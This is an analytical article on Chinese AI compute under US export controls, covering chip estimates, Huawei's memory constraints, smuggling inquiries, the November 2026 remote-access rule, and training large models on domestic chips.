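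When a company in Japan downloads Qwen and runs it on its own servers, Alibaba gains influence without using any of its own chips. But if Chinese factories, hospitals and ministries are to use AI all day, someone has to supply the chips for inference, and they will need more chips as they use more agents. Robotics needs fewer data-centre chips, because much of the difficulty lies in building robots cheaply and collecting data on how they move, so a shortage probably does the least harm there.

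Chan also says that Chinese companies chose this path in part because they were short of compute. The strategy is therefore partly a result of the controls, and some of these companies would presumably train larger models if they could. He does not recommend ending the controls. He told the committee that they had slowed Chinese AI in the near term, though Chinese models trail the best American ones by only several months or more. He also said the controls might speed up China's chip industry in the longer run. His main advice was to put more effort into American energy, open models and research.

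Chan and McGuire disagree more about why Chinese cloud companies spend so little on data centres. McGuire thinks it is mainly because they can't get the chips, while Chan thinks they are also short of capital. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If Chan is right, lifting the controls would add less compute than it does in McGuire's scenario, because Chinese companies could not afford that much. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered $35 billion of Nvidia's workstation cards, which supports McGuire's view, even if they inflated the orders in the hope of getting a fraction of them.

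## How much computing power do Chinese firms have despite the controls?

Chinese firms had access to computing power equivalent to roughly 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (H100e) in early 2026, and may have about 4.6 million H100e by the end of the year. They make some of the chips in China, import some legally, smuggle some in and rent others abroad. Legal imports and Chinese production can be estimated fairly well from company accounts and shipment data. Smuggling and renting are much harder to observe, and the true figure for each could be anywhere from about half to twice the best estimate.

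The most complete public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria (April 2026). Zakaria added up the chips from all four sources and converted them to H100e by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic. The table uses his totals. The yearly additions come from other estimates, explained below. These additions cover different periods, so they can't be added together.

| Source of compute | Total by early 2026 (H100e) | 90% range | Yearly or other recent addition (H100e) |
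|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 880,000 in 2026, Huawei only |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | About 80,000 in one quarter of 2026 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 480,000 in 2025 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 1.8 million projected for 2027, without new rules |
| All four | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

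Assuming that all the rented chips are American designs, about two-thirds of this compute still ran on American chips after three and a half years of controls. By early 2026, the controls had not driven Chinese developers off Nvidia's CUDA software, the outcome that supporters of engagement fear.

Nick Corvino's sequel, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, provides a rough check on the total by estimating how much compute Chinese developers need to train and run their models. It also got about 2.8 million H100e, but Corvino considers this method the less precise of the two, so the close agreement is probably partly luck. For another rough check, a reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with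 the 1.8 million H100e inside China that Zakaria's figures imply.

The legal imports include about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e. Zakaria thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference, and if each counted as one H100, legal imports would total 1.7 million H100e. Most of the other legal imports are A100s, A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold before the October 2023 rule.

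### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in Zakaria's count. Other Chinese companies also sell many chips, but most of those chips are weak. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had sold about 470,000, which have the combined computing power of only 70,500 H100s.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so its total output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. The gap is probably wider in practice, because Huawei's CANN software uses its chips less efficiently than CUDA uses Nvidia's.

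But Nvidia's worldwide sales are a misleading measure of what Chinese firms gain. Huawei adds 880,000 H100e in 2026, nearly as much as all Chinese chipmakers had supplied in total by early that year.

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS gave the lowest, telling Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected 805,000 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and called Kessler's number "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI estimates 800,000. McGuire also used 800,000, as a deliberately generous assumption. He described it as double the highest public estimates, although SemiAnalysis had published its higher figure three months earlier.

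Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as Huawei's own production. Patel and colleagues found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, which are single pieces of silicon, so this was enough for nearly 1.5 million 910Cs. Huawei has used shell companies to place orders with TSMC. A 910C teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC dies and South Korean memory.

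Huawei could therefore have built far fewer than 800,000 Ascends from Chinese parts alone. But 800,000 is a more convincing estimate of how many it shipped than 200,000. Patel and colleagues calculated the higher number from supplies of dies and memory, and The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which would be a very steep rise from 200,000. Much of the 2025 output resulted from a failure to enforce the controls, so it is weak evidence of how well Chinese factories were doing. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the last of its foreign stockpile in 2026.

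### Why memory holds Huawei back

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is hard to make because it requires stacking memory dies. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produces ordinary memory in quantity but began 2026 with very little HBM. Huawei has relied on foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues calculated that China had procured 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of US memory controls in December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance.

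Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how much Huawei still depends on that stock:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs use slower Chinese memory in place of HBM.
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled in 2024 or that smugglers brought in during 2025.
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs use Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 more 950DTs use smuggled HBM.

Only about one in six of Huawei's Ascend chips has Chinese high-bandwidth memory. A 910C has about 0.77 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100 and a 950 about 0.5 times, so chips with foreign memory provide roughly 40% of Huawei's computing power for the year. Once the stockpile of foreign memory is gone, Chinese memory makers will have to expand production substantially to keep Huawei's output steady.

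Huawei has partly worked around the HBM shortage. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that it could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. By Epoch AI's figures, it will make almost exactly a million without any, because it redesigned half of those chips to use slower memory. The redesigned chip, the 950PR, reads data at half the speed of the 910C. Huawei intends it for processing users' prompts, a stage of inference where memory speed matters less.

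### Factories and defects

Chinese manufacturing technology also limits how good each chip can be. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it has to print its finest patterns in several passes on older machines. That slows production, raises costs and makes errors more likely.

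The share of dies that work, called the yield, falls quickly as dies get bigger. If defects land at random on the silicon, the share of dies without any is about:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

If there were 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would work, compared with 45% of dies the size of the 950's (400 square millimetres). Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei moved to smaller dies. Huawei gets more working silicon from each wafer, but each 950 is slower than a 910C.

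For now, SMIC can make more Ascend dies than Huawei has memory for. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could have supplied enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs. They calculated that Huawei could build more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every die SMIC's advanced production lines could make. That would be about 3.8 million H100e, more than Chinese firms had from all sources at the start of the year and more than the three million H200s in McGuire's scenario for unrestricted American sales.

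That figure is an upper limit, since SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' chips, and SemiAnalysis argues for tighter controls. Even half of it would add far more than any sale of H200s that Washington and Beijing have allowed. The controls on memory and chip-making machines therefore matter at least as much as those on Nvidia. Beijing seems to see memory as the main shortage. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators asked Washington in 2025 to relax the HBM controls, but not to restore access to TSMC or advanced lithography machines.

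These controls had large gaps when Patel and colleagues wrote. CXMT was not on the Entity List, and it had stockpiled years' worth of equipment. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the machinery, often matched new American rules six months late or not at all, and Chinese companies placed rush orders in the meantime.

### Huawei's plans to 2030

Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips with each of the next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process will fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area, so Huawei will have to get most of the gain from larger dies or more dies per package. Huawei wants to start stacking layers of circuits vertically in 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to do something similar in 2028 with much denser silicon.

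Chinese memory production should grow quickly over the same period. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's chips will do about nine times as much computing per gigabyte of memory in 2028, up from nearly three times in 2026. Multiplying the two gaps for 2028 gives:

11 × 9 ≈ 100

If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, its output would reach about 11%.

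In September, Huawei said its Ascend 960DT training chip would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The earlier launch will help only to the extent that Huawei can get memory for the chips.

### Smuggled chips

The best estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of that was smuggled in 2025. Zakaria's lower figure of 452,000 is well within the range. The two estimates differ mainly because Epoch thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count for more H100e per chip.

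Epoch estimated the same quantity in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing or been diverted, which come to about 282,000 H100e. It discounted this total because courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling, with a central guess that a quarter of the trade is detected, and got about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the likely sales of each, and got about 700,000.

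The total from known cases depends heavily on two of them, which make up almost 90% of it. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, or about 141,000 H100e. The other is Megaspeed, at 111,000 H100e. Without those two, only 30,000 H100e would remain, though Epoch would still have its evidence from sellers inside China.

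Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Megaspeed case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 200,000 H100e. Such gaps can have innocent causes. For instance, an importer may record where goods originally came from, while the exporter records only their next stop. The data are consistent with large-scale smuggling but don't prove it, and they probably cover some of the same chips as the known cases.

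### The Megaspeed inquiry

The Singapore company Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI used. Nvidia's checks of the company's sites accounted for about 86,000. Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

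The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) set out the history in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

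The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List only in November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). That was 17 months after the inspection and less than two weeks after Jensen Huang's resignation drew attention to the case. The joint statement praises the work of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose critics accuse him of stalling a crackdown on chip diversion.

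As of early December the inquiry could still end without charges. Prosecutors have sent Nvidia subpoenas in the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases but regard it as a witness, not a target, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*. The amounts at stake may be larger than the missing chips suggest, since Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that needs a US licence to enter China, according to Reuters' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). However, some of that hardware may not have been delivered, and Megaspeed also had a legal business renting chips to Chinese companies, including Alibaba.

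### Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent Nvidia's newest chips legally if the chips stayed in someone else's data centre outside China. Much of this capacity is in South-East Asia. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, rents from DayOne and Bridge, two of the region's largest data-centre borrowers, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*.

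ChinaTalk's April estimate, by Zakaria, put rented compute at more than a third of the Chinese total. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which ChinaTalk published in November, used a new model and lowered the estimate to about a fifth. If we count only compute good enough to train the most advanced models, the rented share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100e, because rented chips are newer and sit in much larger clusters.

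Chinese developers seem able to use rented chips for large training runs. Zakaria doubted this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but during training the chips exchange data constantly with each other and very little with researchers in Beijing. ChinaTalk itself now counts the rented clusters among the most useful that Chinese developers have. It cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs that four Chinese developers had used Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled, for six leading models.

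In October, ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported projections by the Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the H200 study. The institute expected rented compute to grow from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, and total Chinese compute from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. Renting would supply more than 40% of the growth and nearly a third of the 2027 total. The institute also expected American designs to provide about 65% of Chinese compute in 2027, almost the same share as in Zakaria's count.

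The figure of 4.6 million looks reasonable. If we add Huawei's 2026 output and the H200s that reached the mainland to Zakaria's 2.8 million, and assume that smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, we get about 4.3 million. Other Chinese chipmakers and any growth in renting would add to that.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November the United States moved to restrict this trade. The new rule took effect three days later, and National Law Review (2026) sets out its main parts:

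- An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit also covers companies from Macau and from other countries on the same American list, such as Russia and Iran. Data centres that share work count as one.
- A data centre that already has the chips needs permission before it starts renting that much to such companies.
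- Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.
- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whatever their use, because Washington sees a high risk of diversion there. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments every month.

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The large training run described earlier, which would take ten weeks on 10,000 H200s, would take two and a half years on 760 H100s. Anyone who wants to rent a Chinese developer enough compute for a leading model will therefore need a licence. BIS will decide case by case and, according to ChinaTalk, has not said what factors it will consider for data centres.

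The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, but it covers only systems that do nothing else and excludes any that generate new content. Chips that rank videos can be switched to training a language model, so BIS will need good information about what is running on them. ChinaTalk also notes that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, though it expects BIS to clarify this.

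The rule also tightens controls on the kind of trade that gave Huawei its TSMC dies. Until November, chip factories and packaging companies could in some cases certify that a Chinese designer's advanced chip fell outside the controls. The rule allows this in fewer cases, and designers will generally need approval from BIS.

### Is the rule legal, and will Washington enforce it?

*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, concludes that it is unclear whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without a new law. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services, which Congress has not passed.

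The part about new shipments is probably the safest, since BIS already controls exports according to what the buyer will do with them. The order to existing data centres looks weaker because, as WilmerHale points out, the rule doesn't identify which prohibition those operators would break by carrying on without a licence. But most of them will want to buy more Nvidia chips, and the threat that BIS will block those purchases may be enough to make them comply, however a court would rule on the service itself.

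Enforcement also depends on an administration that is divided about the policy. BIS described its own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests that Commerce did not want it. ChinaTalk, which strongly favours the rule, doubts that Commerce will enforce it. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that BIS did at least publish guidance on 1 December, which gives some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to get permission.

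If BIS does enforce it, Washington should also learn much more about who uses American chips. Exporters have to keep records of the checks data centres run on their customers, and BIS expects exporters to treat a data centre's failure to answer questions as a warning sign. Zakaria had to guess how much compute was rented largely because no government collected this information.

### The first effects

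Banks reacted before BIS had ruled on any licence. Companies that rent out chips usually borrow to buy them, with their customers' contracts as security, and data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023. A loan is much riskier if Washington can stop the main customer from using the chips. Within two weeks the new rule had disrupted several deals:

- Banks stopped work on a $480 million loan to Aolani, a Singapore company, for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use in Malaysia. Some bankers described the loan as dead, according to The Straits Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*.
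- Some lenders delayed a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge, and at least one fund dropped out of a $300 million loan for chips in Thailand that Tencent would use, as NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* reports.
- Zankore, an Indonesian company that Nvidia is helping to develop, could not draw on a loan of up to $3.1 billion while its banks asked whether the chips could legally go to Indonesia. The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* adds that lenders may now want to see an American licence before they release money for chips.

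These delays affect future deliveries more than the chips that Chinese firms already rent. At Epoch AI's price of about $40,000 for a B300, Aolani could buy at most 12,000 of them with its loan, or about 27,000 H100e, roughly 2% of the 1.2 million in ChinaTalk's estimate. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. The existing clusters will be at risk from February, when the operators' deadline passes.

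Chinese compute would keep growing even if the rule worked as its supporters hope. By the Institute for Progress's projections, the total at the end of 2027 would be 8.8 million H100e without the rule, 7 million if rented compute stayed at its 2026 level, and 6 million if Chinese firms lost all of it. Chinese firms would probably make up some of the loss from other sources. Smuggling becomes more profitable when legal supply shrinks, and Epoch AI thinks this happened after Washington stopped H20 sales in 2025. Beijing could also replace half of the 1.2 million H100e that ChinaTalk counts by letting in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

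## What can Chinese firms build with lower-end and domestic chips?

Chinese companies can now train very large language models without Nvidia chips. In 2026, the delivery company Meituan trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips. DeepSeek has enough Huawei chips to serve most of its users. But the developers of several leading Chinese models still seem to rely on Nvidia for training, and some have used its Blackwell chips, which the US government has never let them buy. Huawei's chips can do the same work, but they need more time, money and electricity, and the difference is much larger for training than for inference.

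### How engineers make up for weaker chips

A weaker chip may do less arithmetic per second, have less memory, read that memory more slowly, or exchange data more slowly with other chips. Engineers have a remedy for each weakness, though some remedies make another weakness worse.

The largest saving comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for any one token, according to the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Only the parameters in use need arithmetic, so by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training it on 33 trillion tokens took:

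6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters every time would have taken 33 times as many calculations. Using fewer doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the chips still have to store every expert. They also have to send each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs, which puts more load on the links between chips.

Storing a model's parameters in fewer bits reduces the memory it needs. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take up 3.2 terabytes, filling 50 chips with 64 gigabytes each. DeepSeek stores the experts, which make up nearly all of the model, in 4 bits, so it would fit on about 13. Fewer bits can also speed up the arithmetic, but only on chips with circuits for the format. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) points out that Huawei's Ascend 910C has no circuits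 for FP8, the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek trains its models; Huawei's newer 950 series has them.

Long texts also take up memory, because a model stores a record of the earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, and reads it each time it writes a new one. V4-Pro compresses this cache and reads only part of it in detail. With a million tokens of text, it needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the arithmetic per token that DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, needed. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a similar method that Meituan developed and tested on models of 69 billion and 560 billion parameters. Meituan's method also makes the chip read neighbouring blocks of memory instead of scattered ones, which uses the chip's memory bandwidth more efficiently.

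Developers can also use more chips, provided the chips don't spend their time waiting for each other. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, which DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under the 2022 rule. The H800 matched the H100 at arithmetic, but its links to other chips were less than half as fast. DeepSeek reported that it restricted each token to experts on at most four servers, reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, and scheduled the work so that one batch of data travelled while the chips computed another.

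The main training run took about 54 days. DeepSeek trained V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so each H800 did about 340 trillion useful operations per second, or 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak. Much of the arithmetic was in 8 bits, which runs twice as fast, so DeepSeek left a fair amount of the chip's speed unused.

With V4, DeepSeek worked out how fast the links between chips need to be. It split the model's experts into groups, so that a chip sends data for one group while it computes another. Communication then adds no time as long as each transfer finishes before the computing does. For V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for 6.1 trillion operations per second. A chip that performs 800 trillion operations per second therefore needs about 130 gigabytes per second, and faster links would not speed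 up this step. A chip with slower arithmetic needs less link speed. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, where it made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as strong versions without it. DeepSeek released the CUDA version of the code.

### LongCat 2.0, trained on Chinese chips

Meituan announced LongCat-2.0 in June 2026. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model's download page, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token. Meituan trained and deployed the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", groups of servers with fast links and chips designed for AI. Initial training covered more than 35 trillion tokens and took "millions of accelerator-days", and the engineers never had to go back to an earlier saved version. The page doesn't include the chip's name or the number used, but Meituan's announcement gave a figure of 50,000 domestic chips,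 according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*.

The rule of thumb gives the size of the job:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nearly the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about three times as much as Meituan's previous large model, which the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes. To turn it into days, suppose that each chip performs 380 trillion 16-bit operations per second, half as many as an Ascend 910C. Suppose also that the cluster uses 30% of that, the share Huawei has reported for a well-tuned training run on about 6,000 Ascends:

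1.0 × 10²⁵ ÷ (50,000 × 380 trillion × 0.30) ≈ 1.8 million seconds, or 20 days

A large cluster also loses time to failures and restarts. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume it makes progress between 40% and 75% of the time, which would stretch 20 days to between 27 and 51. Their central estimate is 33 days.

Meituan's wording suggests a slightly slower run. If "millions" means at least two million accelerator-days, the run took at least 40 days on 50,000 chips. Each chip would then have averaged at most 58 trillion useful operations per second, about a sixth of the H800 average in training DeepSeek-V3.

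Outsiders disagree about which Huawei chip Meituan used. Many think it was the 910C, though neither company has confirmed this, according to xyzlabs in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham rule out the 910C because Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and a 910C has 128. They favour the older 910B, which has 64. But a 910C consists of two 64-gigabyte dies, which software can treat as separate chips. For this reason, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from a Shenzhen institute that trained a model on 910Cs, gives the memory as 64 gigabytes. So Meituan could still have used 910Cs, and if it counted dies, its 50,000 chips would be 25,000 910Cs.

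Huawei got millions of Ascend dies from TSMC and bought much of its memory from South Korea. If Meituan's chips were made from these parts, LongCat shows what engineers can do with Huawei's design and software, but not that Chinese factories can supply such a cluster.

Meituan had to design the model and the cluster around the chips. Memory was the main bottleneck. The engineers grouped up to 48 machines in each superpod, which they say raised training throughput by about 30%. They split the work among the chips in six ways and put 135 billion of the parameters into a table of common word sequences, which the model looks up instead of computing. They also wrote their own tools to catch memory errors and route around failed hardware, according to Tabbit's summary of the company's technical blog. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, Meituan said the software community around these chips was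 "still less developed" than Nvidia's.

The resulting model, LongCat-2.0, is good but not a leading one. In Meituan's own comparison, it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. Tests by others place it lower, near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models.

Smaller teams have also trained models on Chinese chips. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 224 accelerators from Hygon, another Chinese chip designer. The developers needed a lot of help from engineers at Sugon, which supplied the servers.

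### What DeepSeek does with its Huawei chips

DeepSeek said in April that it had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Ascends for some of the training. Huawei did not specify in its statement whether this was pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens of text, or post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Post-training usually takes much less compute.

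A better clue came in July, when a transcript of a private investor meeting leaked. In it, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Blackwells. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that such a fleet could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if it mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash. They estimate demand for DeepSeek's paid services at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, so the Huawei chips could plausibly handle most of DeepSeek's inference.

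These chips could also do much of the later training, a large part of which is reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers to a problem and the developer rewards the good ones. Most of the chips' time goes to generating answers, which is inference.

Updating all of a model's parameters is harder. In July a group that included Huawei said it had done this with V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Tom's Hardware was sceptical, partly because the announcement omitted how efficiently the chips had worked. *SLAI T-Rex*, which appears to describe the same project, reports their efficiency.

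With the publicly available software, the 910Cs ran at only 11.67% of their peak speed. Communication took up 52% of the chips' working time, much of it because their memory was limited. The usual training method stores a 32-bit copy of every parameter and two running averages, or 12 bytes per parameter. For 1.6 trillion parameters, that is 19 terabytes, which alone would fill 300 devices with 64 gigabytes each. To make everything fit, the engineers initially had to split each layer of the model among four devices, which had to keep exchanging partial results.

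The team moved some of the data to the servers' ordinary memory and fetched it back in pieces while the chips worked on other pieces. It split part of the model across two devices instead of four, merged many small operations, and rewrote the slowest kernels. Utilisation rose to 34.22%, close to what DeepSeek got from its H800s in 2024. But the job was small. The team specialised V4-Pro for planning problems such as scheduling and transport, and raised its average score on four tests from 70% to 77%.

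The kernel work may matter more to the policy debate than the score does. The team built an AI agent that rewrites kernels for Ascend chips, measures their speed and tries again. If AI agents can do this well, moving off CUDA will take far fewer engineers, which would weaken the case for engagement.

Building with domestic chips is still hard for most companies. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes how its engineers moved two ordinary projects to Huawei's Ascend chips, one of them for testing medical models, and calls the work "far from a recompile". They attributed most of their trouble to the chip and Huawei's software, not to their own models.

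None of this shows that DeepSeek used Ascends for V4's initial training. It had tried to train an earlier model, R2, on them, with Huawei's engineers on site, but reportedly never completed a successful run and went back to Nvidia. The reasons given in August 2025 were unstable chips, slow links between chips, and gaps in Huawei's CANN software.

### Why one Nvidia chip can equal three Ascends or ten

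Liang's exchange rate of four Huawei chips to one Blackwell is fair for inference but not for training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham compared the GB300, among Nvidia's best Blackwells, with Huawei's recent chips:

| Basis of comparison | Ascends needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory size and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Arithmetic in the same number format | About 5 |
| Inference | 3 to 5 |
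| Training | 8 to 10 |

Nvidia's lead in inference falls between the two hardware ratios because inference needs both arithmetic, where Huawei is furthest behind, and memory bandwidth, where it is closest. A public test gives some support for the range. A rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. The estimate for DeepSeek's fleet running V4-Pro implies 190 to 300 million per Ascend, so each GB300 processed about four to six times as many, though the test used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia.

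In training, the disadvantage is larger than the fivefold gap in arithmetic. The chips have to combine their results at every step, so all of them wait for the slowest. A developer that uses more chips to make up the gap is more likely to have a slow one, and also has more breakdowns. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 5,000 has a failure about every nine hours and a cluster of 50,000 has one about every 53 minutes. Each failure can interrupt the whole run.

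The training ratio is an estimate from a model and could be too high. The Shenzhen team's 34% suggests that well-tuned Ascends can use about as much of their peak speed as Nvidia chips do, at least in a cluster of 1,000. If Huawei's customers can sustain that with 50,000 chips and few interruptions, the ratio should be nearer five or six.

### Which chips trained the best Chinese models?

For years, Chinese developers nearly always used Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. More recently, Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* found that Chinese AI companies were exploring domestic chips but still hiring people with skills in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. ByteDance, for example, wanted a CUDA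 specialist to run its main inference system.

What changed in the past year is the evidence about Blackwells:

- In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled ones. Its unnamed sources said that companies had installed the chips in data centres abroad, waited for inspectors to approve them, then taken the servers apart and shipped them to China, as summarised in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025).
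- In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected the company to remove traces of American chips before releasing it, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*.
- In July Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of obtaining GB300 servers and using more of them in Thailand. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* describes the accusation.

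None of these accusers published technical evidence, but Will DePue's research group, Unemployment Labs, did so in a study on 12 November. The group looked for traces of the hardware in the models, which is possible because these companies publish their models' parameters.

Before training starts, the developer's software fills the model with random-looking numbers. A formula generates them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. But the chip divides the work among its processing units, so where each number ends up in the model depends on how many units the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. The same seed therefore arranges the numbers differently on a Hopper chip than on a B200.

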